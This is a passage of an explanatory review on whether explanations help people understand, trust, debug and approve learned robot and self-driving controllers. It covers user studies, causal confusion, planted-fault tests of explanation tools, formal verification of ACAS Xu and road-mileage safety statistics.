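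The sentence naming the next action did best on survival, at 46.5%. But participants chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. Someone who ignored the explanations and chose survival that often would get about 36% of the survival questions right, so a good part of this result may come from a bias toward choosing survival.

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. A map can mark a ghost as important without showing whether the agent is avoiding it or trying to touch it. Participants seem to have supplied the reason themselves. Their most common answer for the agent trying to lose its lives was that it was eating dots.

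Participants' sense of understanding was a poor predictor of their accuracy. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were barely more accurate than guessing. The chart of rewards got the lowest rating but led to the second-highest accuracy. With the video, confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones, but with the sentence, only 21% of the most confident answers were correct. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, in which people also felt confident but did badly at telling agents apart.

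The video may have done best because it showed the agent playing. No participants watched an ordinary recording for comparison, so it is unclear how much it helped to choose a video of a similar situation. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Operators usually know what a robot is supposed to do, so this test matters most when training has produced a different goal. Even with the best explanation, people failed to identify the goal almost half the time.

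### Better results on narrower questions

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked people why an agent had failed. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The researchers added a second network that works backwards from the action a user expected and its result to generate a picture of the scene in which the agent would have taken that action. For example, if a user expected a warehouse robot to stop at a blue pallet but it drove past, the picture might show a red pallet, and the user would learn that colour affects the robot's choice.

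In the experiment, 70 participants watched a simulated agent struggle to make coffee. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help. Before each attempt, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and the change from 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw generated pictures of what the agent had expected.

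The group with the pictures found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. Even in the hardest case, the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, accuracy rose from 3% to 27%. Participants with the pictures also reported a lower mental workload. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure.

However, the experiment suited the method. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The generated pictures probably resembled that layout, and participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped just as much, but the comparison group didn't get one. An agent trained in many kitchens would also have less definite expectations to show.

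Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested whether people could predict an agent's next move. They distilled the agent's policy into a decision tree, traced the path for the current situation, and had a language model explain the action from the conditions along that path. The agents were a medic and an engineer in a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer might clear rubble as soon as it finds any or explore every room first, and both strategies sometimes lead to the same move.

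The path mattered most at those moments. In 20 cases where the agents were exploring first, explanations based on the path identified this strategy 90% of the time. Explanations based on a record of recent situations and actions never did, because the language model wrongly treated rescue as the agents' priority. That is a reasonable guess about a rescue robot, so the false explanations were plausible.

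In the user study, 29 university students predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. With explanations based on the path, the odds of a correct prediction were four times as high as with no explanation. For example, if 50% of predictions had been right without an explanation, 80% would have been right with one. The students did about as well with these explanations as with ones from a human expert.

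The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations based on the record of situations and actions. The two ratios suggest that the record-based explanations were worse than no explanation. Yet the students found both kinds about equally helpful. In interviews, some admitted that a record-based explanation hadn't matched the agent's strategy, but said they had still liked it at least as much as the other kind. The students also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

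Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations based on a distilled tree may not be faithful, but argue that they only have to be faithful enough to be useful. That is a sensible standard for predicting a robot's next move, but not for establishing why it hit someone. The decision path through the tree also covers only the present action. When rescue agents were about to finish a subtask, the language model correctly predicted the next move from its own explanation in only 40% of cases.

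### Explaining risk

An operator may care more about whether a robot is about to crash than about its next move. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained two extra networks for an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One network estimates the agent's future reward, and the other estimates its risk of breaking a safety rule. *xSRL* added these estimates to a graph that groups similar situations and shows which actions lead from one group to another.

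Each of the 270 participants received the estimates alone, the graph alone, or both. They watched videos of the agent, including some in which an attacker interfered with its actions. They then answered questions about what the agent would do when the risk was high, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct, agent with a safety mechanism | Correct, agent without one |
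|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Graph alone | 73.7% | 60.4% |
| Both | 77.4% | 60.4% |

Adding the estimates to the graph helped a little with the protected agent but not with the unprotected one, which operators have more need to understand. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's separate results for the graph alone average 64.5%, not 73.7%. Every participant received some explanation, so the study can't show how much explanations help compared with only watching the videos.

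The combined graphs also predicted only about a third of the protected agents' actions correctly, so someone could read such a graph perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot would do.

### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is calibrated when people's reliance on a machine matches its reliability. Suppose a car handles 999 of 1,000 motorway merges but only nine of ten roadworks zones. A driver with calibrated trust can relax during the merges and should be ready to brake at the roadworks. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that over-trust can lead to unsafe outcomes, while under-trust may cause people to disengage or check the robot needlessly.

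A driver who is moderately wary everywhere might answer a trust questionnaire the same way as the calibrated driver, but would worry too much about merges and too little about roadworks. A higher trust score is therefore not necessarily an improvement. CW-Net's display was useful on the test track because it made the safety driver more cautious around a cyclist. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, count higher trust as a benefit of their pictures, although their agent had trouble in every scenario. Their questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", so some participants may have rated the error report instead of the agent.

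*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) separates trust from performance more clearly. Thirty people each built a house in the game Minecraft with three robot helpers. The researchers told them that the robots were different, but all three ran the same program. One gave no explanation, one displayed a short phrase about what it was doing, and one displayed its whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. Those who saw only the part of the tree that chose the robot's actions also trusted it more than the robot without explanations, but the tree didn't help anyone build faster.

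### Following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that people can trust a robot too much in an emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room, but for some of them it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in by.

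All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Some still followed it when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, since there was smoke in the hallway and an emergency robot might have had information about where the fire was. The researchers suggest that people saw it as an authority. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the experiment shows how people under pressure respond to a robot, whatever controls it. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* points out that much of the research on trust in robots has relied on scripts, simulations or hidden operators.

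Later researchers have looked for easier ways to run such experiments. Holbrook (2023), who measures over-trust by whether people follow a robot, describes how hard it is to stage an emergency that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in virtual reality. The robot tried to lead people past nearby, familiar exits to a distant one. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical study. This supports using virtual reality for such experiments, but doesn't show that people will follow a faulty robot in every kind of emergency.

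In an online simulation, most people didn't. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot led participants to a meeting room by a needlessly roundabout route. When an alarm went off, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The robot gave a different message to each of four groups of about 60 people, and the researchers used an earlier experiment, in which the robot gave no message, for comparison.

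| What the robot displayed | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| A request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| A request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The empty reason, "because I am a robot", did not differ statistically significantly from no message, so the study is weak evidence that any reason will persuade people. The last two messages did have a significant effect. But the two exits were equally far away, so even the most persuasive reason gave people no real grounds to choose the robot's exit. They could not check the reason, and it came from a robot they had just watched get lost.

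Hour-long experiments also miss how trust can grow with use. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the user who matters most is one who has become too trusting after many routine handovers. By then, wear or a new policy may have changed the robot, but the user's mental model still reflects the first demonstration. The paper recommends studying people over repeated sessions and measuring what they do with the robot rather than asking how they feel about it.

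### Novices, experts and attention

Paleja and colleagues also found that the same explanation can help one person and slow down another. They divided their 30 participants into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast each built a house alone. The novices finished sooner when the robot displayed a short phrase about what it was doing, but the decision tree gave them no advantage. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the robot displayed both its guess about what they were doing and its own policy. The researchers suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about it only slowed them down.

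In a separate experiment, 48 people only watched the game. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions about the robot. Both the phrase and the tree helped viewers understand how the robot was currently making decisions, but only the tree improved their answers about what the robot would do next. An explanation can therefore help people predict a robot's actions when they are only watching, but distract them when they also have their own work to do.

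The researchers wrote these trees by hand, and each had only four leaves. Explanations of a learned controller would probably be longer or less accurate. The researchers also used the data to split participants into novices and experts after the experiment, which left small groups, so another study should test this split before a designer relies on it. All the participants had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so even the novices knew the controls.

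### How long does a takeover allow?

The time a driver has to take over depends on how early the problem becomes apparent. If a hazard is D metres ahead, the car's speed is v, and it can brake at a rate a, the driver can wait at most

t = D / v − v / 2a

seconds before braking. At 30 m/s, a normal motorway speed, with braking of 8 m/s², a hazard that becomes apparent at 100 metres leaves about 1.5 seconds. At 300 metres, the driver has about 8 seconds.

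"Cyclist ahead, take over" takes 1.6 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. If the cyclist were 100 metres away, even this warning would end too late. Nayyar and colleagues compared a 14-word explanation with a 64-word one in their evacuation study. The longer version persuaded no more people and added about 7.5 seconds to the escape. A car at motorway speed travels 224 metres in that time.

Continuous explanations could overload drivers and distract them from their duties, according to a study by Koo and colleagues described in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024). The car could instead alert drivers when it makes a decision about its automated mode, conditions change substantially, a sensor fails, or they have to take over.

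The same review cites a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred explanations just before the car acted rather than afterwards. Kim and colleagues tested passengers on a real road, with an experimenter secretly acting as the automated system. The passengers wanted explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than constantly. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen and colleagues showed people 38 short driving videos and found a similar preference for explanations in near-crashes and emergencies.

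So people most want an explanation when they have the least time to take it in. Their preferences are also weak evidence of which explanations would help them, since Towers and colleagues found that people are poor judges of which explanations they understand. A passenger who wants to know why the car just swerved may only want reassurance, whereas a driver may need to act.

There is some evidence that explanations can help drivers judge a car's behaviour. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations based on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The explanations helped drivers find their bearings in unexpected situations and assess the car's behaviour accurately, but the evidence that they increased trust was mixed. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers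 in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that a visual message may be useless when someone has to intervene, because passengers may be busy with something else.

### Before, during and after the drive

Most of the explanations that improved people's answers took time to study. Videos of past behaviour helped people identify an agent's goal. Pictures of the expected scene helped people find the cause of a failure, but each answer in that study took minutes. Operators could use both in training or after an incident. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Warnings can be shorter when users have this experience. For example, the word "roadworks" is enough for a driver who has seen the car have trouble there.

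While the robot is moving, the evidence favours a short statement of what it is doing or about to do, which people who know the robot well can switch off. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends fast, concise and unobtrusive explanations for deployed robots, and reserves exhaustive ones for developers. Little evidence supports saliency maps as a live display. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants who saw saliency maps did no better than guessing, even though they could take as long as they liked.

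The car can still record a detailed explanation of every action without showing it to the driver. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* suggests keeping such a history for post-trip analysis and forensic investigations. People using the history would have hours instead of seconds to study the explanations, but they would also need much stronger evidence that the explanations were faithful.

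## Does opacity keep engineers from finding and fixing faults?

An engineer who debugs a hand-written controller finds the line that produced the wrong command, changes it and runs the program again. Integral windup, for example, comes from a single term of the PID sum. A learned controller has no such line, so the engineer has to collect situations in which it fails, guess the cause, change the training data or the reward, retrain, and check that nothing else has broken. The guess can easily be wrong, as it was when the safety driver on Motional's test track blamed a traffic cone for the car's stops.

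Retraining also changes many weights at once, so one repair can interfere with another. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained two driving models to stop at stop signs. AutoVLA stopped before the line in 90% of tests when stopping at signs was the only new skill, but in 60% when the researchers had first taught it to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The figures for the other model, ReCogDrive, were 67% and 36%.

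### A policy that brakes for its own brake light

Some faults look like correct behaviour in the training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light to come on. Researchers call this causal confusion.

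Suppose the training data is ten minutes of driving at 10 images a second, or 6,000 images. The driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each, and a brake light visible in each image shows whether the driver was braking one image earlier. A policy that copies the light starts and stops braking one image late, so it makes two errors each time the driver brakes. That is 40 errors in 6,000 images, so the policy is right 99.3% of the time. It would do just as well on similar recordings held back for testing. But on the road the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes. If a safety driver taps the brake, the light comes on and the policy keeps braking, because its own braking keeps the light on.

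The fault is hard to see in the recordings because a hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the hazard as a common cause of the braking and the light. An engineer can separate the hazard from the light by editing the images. The policy brakes when the light is on and the road is empty, but not when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. In the recordings, each of these combinations lasts only a tenth of a second at a time. Once the engineer knows the cause, they can simply cover the dashboard in the images and retrain the policy.

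The engineer could find this fault by reading the policy if it were a small decision tree, but with a network, someone has to suspect that the light is causing the fault before they can test for it.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for five tasks. In Pong, the policy with this added input predicted the expert's recorded moves better but earned less reward when it played. They also cite experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely.

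De Haan and colleagues looked for the true causes without needing a person to suggest which input was at fault. They trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different combinations and recorded the rewards. Thirty inputs have over a billion combinations, so the researchers estimated a separate weight for each input from a limited number of runs. On two simple control tasks, the search identified the correct inputs and thereby recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. However, the method needs inputs that each represent one thing, and it did worse when the researchers mixed them together. They left realistic driving to future work.

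Learning a reward instead of copying actions doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues found causal confusion in reward functions trained on people's preferences for three robot tasks, even when they used many preferences.

### Can explanation tools reveal a planted fault?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a fault of this kind to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used image classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about controllers. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, and the network learned to use the tag to judge age. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network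 as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images produced the answer linked to that signal more than 85% of the time.

Saliency maps marked the tag in images that contained it. Maps of images without the tag gave no clear warning, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also marked the tag for networks that didn't rely on it, which could send an engineer looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

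The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible planted signals. The faulty network received a low median score of 2 only from those who knew and who also saw how much it relied on named concepts. Participants who didn't know gave it a median of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation, so the explanations made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

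In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations worked best for confirming a suspicion, much as saliency maps did in the Atari experiments. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be able to detect unknown signals.

Tests on control tasks have had more encouraging results, and *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the position of the player's ship from an agent trained on the game Space Invaders. Counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. In a study of ASQ-IT, the search tool for clips of behaviour, participants' first guesses about a controller were correct less often than those of people who saw a fixed summary. They did better than that group only after using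 the tool to check their guesses. Neither result involved a repair, but Tappler and colleagues (2025) measured one. Their method, LEGIBLE, raised a policy's total reward in simulated motorway driving by up to 273% without retraining.

These studies used different faults and different tasks, so they don't show which method helps most. Rachum and colleagues propose a direct comparison. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, would receive a deliberately broken controller and one explanation method, and try to repair the controller. If P is the controller's performance, the score would be

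(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

A complete repair scores 1. The researchers would also run the coding agent without any explanation method, because the agent might find the fault by testing the controller or reading its training program.

One planned fault multiplies a reward by 0.3 instead of 0.99 for each step of delay. A treasure worth 10 that is three steps away then counts for 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away counts for 0.3, so the controller heads for the small treasure. A saliency map could correctly mark the small treasure and still distract the coding agent from the fault, a single number in the training program. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse in this way. So far they have published a design but no results.

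### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

When a robot has learned by imitation, its faults may come from particular recordings. An engineer could remove each recording in turn, retrain and test the robot, but that would take far too long. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the effects without retraining. They run the trained robot m times and mark each run as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1). For each recording, they then estimate I, how much more likely the actions in a run would become if the recording had more weight in training. Apart from a scaling factor, the recording's score is

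score = (1/m) Σ R · I

Suppose a recording has an I of 3 for a failed run and 1 for a successful run. Its score is (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1, so the recording probably does more harm than good.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally unless another book lay on top, in which case it had to pull vertically. In the recordings it learned from, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. When the researchers tested the robot against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. Removing low-scoring recordings and retraining the robot raised its success rate to 84%. In another task, the researchers secretly shifted the weight inside a bin so that sliding it no longer worked. The robot failed every time because it had learned mainly to slide the bin. After retraining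 on recordings chosen by score, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

These repairs are large, even with only 25 attempts per test. But CUPID ranks recordings and doesn't identify what is wrong with them. The researchers knew about the white background because they had designed the task. They also kept the background white in the test, so the result doesn't show whether the retrained robot ignores the background or just pulls vertically more often. Scoring all the recordings takes about as much computation as training the robot, which would be a lot for a large model. The October team that used an internal feature of π0.5 to select training data for removal also faced the question of what the selected recordings had in common.

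### Explaining failures when conditions change

General-purpose robot models often fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) studied this problem in Octo, a model trained on recordings of real robots. Octo did much worse in an industrial simulation, although the tasks and images had changed little. The researchers adapted Grad-CAM, which makes saliency maps from a network's internal responses, to see which parts of the image Octo relied on. They concluded that Octo had trouble with unfamiliar images and with connecting instructions to the scene. They used this diagnosis to develop guidelines for future models, but they do not report a repaired version of Octo.

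*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which disturbance to remove to help the robot now. It estimates how much removing each disturbance would reduce the risk of failure. Its estimates had about a third of the error of estimates from leading vision-language models. In one run on a real arm, the researchers added a distracting object, blur, fog and near-darkness in sequence. The method gave high priority to the fog and the lighting, and low priority to the object. After someone corrected the lighting, the arm completed its task. This repair was useful, but it didn't change the controller, which would still fail in another dark room.

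### Describing failures as they happen

A vision-language model can also use images of a robot at work to describe what went wrong. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on more than 36,000 examples, many of them failures they made by altering successful plans and movements. Guardian compares images from before and after each movement, writes its reasoning, and judges whether the movement succeeded. It also checks plans before the robot starts. Across four test sets, it recognised 91% of successful movements and 76% of failed ones. It was much better at detecting that a gripper hadn't closed than that an object had ended up in the wrong place.

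The researchers also examined Guardian's own mistakes on three sets of real-world images. In each set, 68% to 93% of the mistakes began with a wrong description of the images, and the rest with wrong reasoning from a correct description. These are errors in judging the robot, so the figures don't show how often the robot itself fails because of perception. In all 300 cases that the researchers checked, Guardian's verdict matched the conclusion of its written reasoning. They call this faithfulness, but it shows only that the verdict and the reasoning are consistent.

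When Guardian detected a failure, the robot made a new plan or tried the movement again, up to three times. This raised average success on ten simulated tasks from 45% to 54%. The table combines results from three tasks on a real robot arm, with and without a person moving or swapping objects during the attempt.

| Model checking the robot | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
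| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Model trained on failures, without written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Most of the improvement came from detecting failures and trying again. Written reasoning added only three successes in undisturbed attempts and five in disturbed ones, which could be due to chance. The robot's policy stayed the same throughout. An engineer who reads "The gripper missed the plate" knows where to look, but not why the policy sent the gripper to the wrong place.

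### Are tests and data enough?

Luo and colleagues' work on pedestrians is an example of repairing a model without explaining its failures. They inserted a parked vehicle and a hidden pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets, so that the pedestrian appeared between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds before a collision. After each round of training, they measured how often the model failed at each of four levels of difficulty, and divided new training scenes among the levels in proportion to the failure rates. For example, failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% would split 400 new scenes into 160, 120, 80 and 40.

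After five rounds, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 39% to 77%, judged by the paths it planned, and AutoVLA's rose from 26% to 58%. In matching scenes without a pedestrian, unnecessary braking stayed at or below 1.3%. On a real car, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five attempts, up from one of five. This result is promising, but there were too few attempts to rule out chance.

Other researchers are automating the same cycle. *VLAMotor* (2026) searches for failures in robot models and retrains the models on corrected examples. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to generate demonstrations that target a model's weaknesses.

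The pedestrian experiments also show how a single test result can mislead. When Luo and colleagues excluded scenes without pedestrians from the training data, the collision-free rate rose to 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. They discovered this through better tests, without having to explain the network. More detailed tests showed that both repaired models had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle but had improved little at braking after the pedestrian appeared. Careful drivers also slow down beside parked vehicles, so this is a real improvement, but it may not help much when a pedestrian steps out with no parked vehicle nearby.

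To check that retraining hadn't damaged other skills, the researchers limited how much the model's error on the original recordings could rise. This is a sensible precaution, but a policy with causal confusion can pass such a check, as the one that copied the brake light would have.

When engineers can reproduce a failure and vary the conditions around it, the evidence so far favours tests and data over explanation tools. Engineers have used tests and data to fix faults in robots and driving models, with large measured improvements, while explanation tools have mostly helped people who already suspected what was wrong. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when the tests don't separate the real cause of a failure from something that usually occurs with it.

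Suppose an engineer tries to repair the brake-light policy by adding thousands of recordings of sudden stops, without knowing that the policy responds to the dashboard light. The car may start to brake for pedestrians and pass every road test, yet still stop on an empty motorway if the light flickers. The engineer could expose this fault by editing the light in one image, but would only think to do so if they suspected the light.

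## Can a controller be approved without being understood?

Regulators can check how often a self-driving car crashes even if they can't find out why it brakes. People accept many things on that basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Trials and long experience show that these drugs work, which is enough for most purposes.

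### Is reliability enough?

The case for approving opaque systems often starts from medicine, where explanations have done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, where people know little about causes, a good test result is better evidence than a good explanation, and a regulator who insists on a readable but less accurate system accepts avoidable deaths. But approval should cover only the tasks on which the system has been tested, so a car with a good record on dry city streets would not be approved for snow.

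Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She has little faith in such explanations, because one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and engineers then have two models to debug. She also denies that interpretable models usually perform worse. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that takes more than 130 items of information, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three short rules, mainly about age and past offences, are equally accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data produced larger gains.

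Rudin's evidence applies to only part of a robot. In both examples the inputs have meanings, such as a person's age or a cable's history, whereas a camera supplies pixels. She acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her work was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, not driving. A planner that receives a list of road users is much more like her examples than the network that finds those road users in the camera image.

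Another objection to requiring explanations is that people can't explain themselves either. A driver who brakes for a child can't describe what her neurons did, and the reason she gives may be a rationalisation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They propose that machines should justify their decisions as people do, by describing beliefs and goals rather than their inner architecture. A self-driving car that braked might report that it took a shape for a pedestrian and meant to avoid it.

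Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that opacity is more dangerous in machines. People make decisions in stable and similar ways, while machines differ in their data and goals, and change quickly. Hill's main example is the fear that a powerful AI could destroy humanity, but his point also applies to a driving test. An examiner can judge a learner in under an hour because the examiner already knows a lot about people, such as that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat. Nobody has this background knowledge about a network, which might have learned to brake whenever a dashboard light comes on.

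Hill gives a good reason to demand more evidence about a machine than about a human driver, but he doesn't show that the extra evidence has to be an explanation. A proof, a long enough record or a reliable backup might be enough instead, and each works better for some controllers than for others.

### Proving that an output stays in bounds

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network obeys a rule for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Take a tiny network that turns two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, into a braking command u. Both readings lie between 0 and 1:

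h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  u = h₁ + h₂

The rule is that u must never exceed 1.5. A verifier can start by propagating the ranges through the network. Each difference is at most 1, so each neuron's output is at most 1, and u is at most 2. This doesn't settle whether u can exceed 1.5, because 2 is only an upper limit that u may never reach.

The verifier then splits the region in two. Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is 0, so u = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Everywhere else, h₁ is 0, so u = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the network always obeys the rule. Testing individual inputs could not have established this, because there are infinitely many.

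Every neuron of this kind has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid most of these by first tightening the ranges, which rules out one case for many neurons, and then checking both cases only for the rest.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

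In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that could check whether these networks obey given rules. One rule was that the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Reluplex proved that most of the networks obey this rule. It also found situations in which some networks broke other rules, which gave the engineers exact cases to repair.

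Someone can have such a proof without knowing what any of the 300 neurons does. But the proof covers only one piece of advice at a time. To show that two aircraft never collide, engineers also need a model of how the aircraft move, how accurate their sensors are and how quickly the drone responds. People also have to write the rules, and participants in the studies of formal specifications often approved rules that allowed a robot to lose.

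### Why cameras defeat the proof

The region for ACAS Xu is easy to write down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a driving network that takes camera images, the rule would have to begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian". Nobody can write a formula for that set of images, which is why engineers train networks to find pedestrians.

Researchers usually prove something narrower. They take one photograph, allow each pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. As early as 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly a fiftieth of the size of a 7-billion-weight VLA. Even then, the tools only had to handle small pixel changes to a given picture. Such a proof covers slight camera noise but not the same pedestrian one step further to the left,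 because moving an object changes many pixels by large amounts.

Engineers can instead verify the planner that comes after perception. Its input might be a list of road users with their positions and speeds, so engineers can again specify the region of inputs that the proof covers. The proof shows that the car brakes for any pedestrian on the list, but not that the list includes every pedestrian or that everything on it is real. A car with a fully verified planner could still mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. End-to-end networks often have no such list, so engineers can't verify them this way.

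### How many miles are enough?

Testing on the road avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian, because real pedestrians turn up. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is safer than some benchmark rate F, one needs enough failure-free miles that a car at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of matching them:

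(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05,  n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − F) is close to −F when F is small.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers can't establish a car's safety by test-driving alone before releasing it.

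Ten years after that report, Waymo has almost reached the figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Quartz (2026) gives over 220 million through March, so the fleet was covering roughly 17 million miles a month. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

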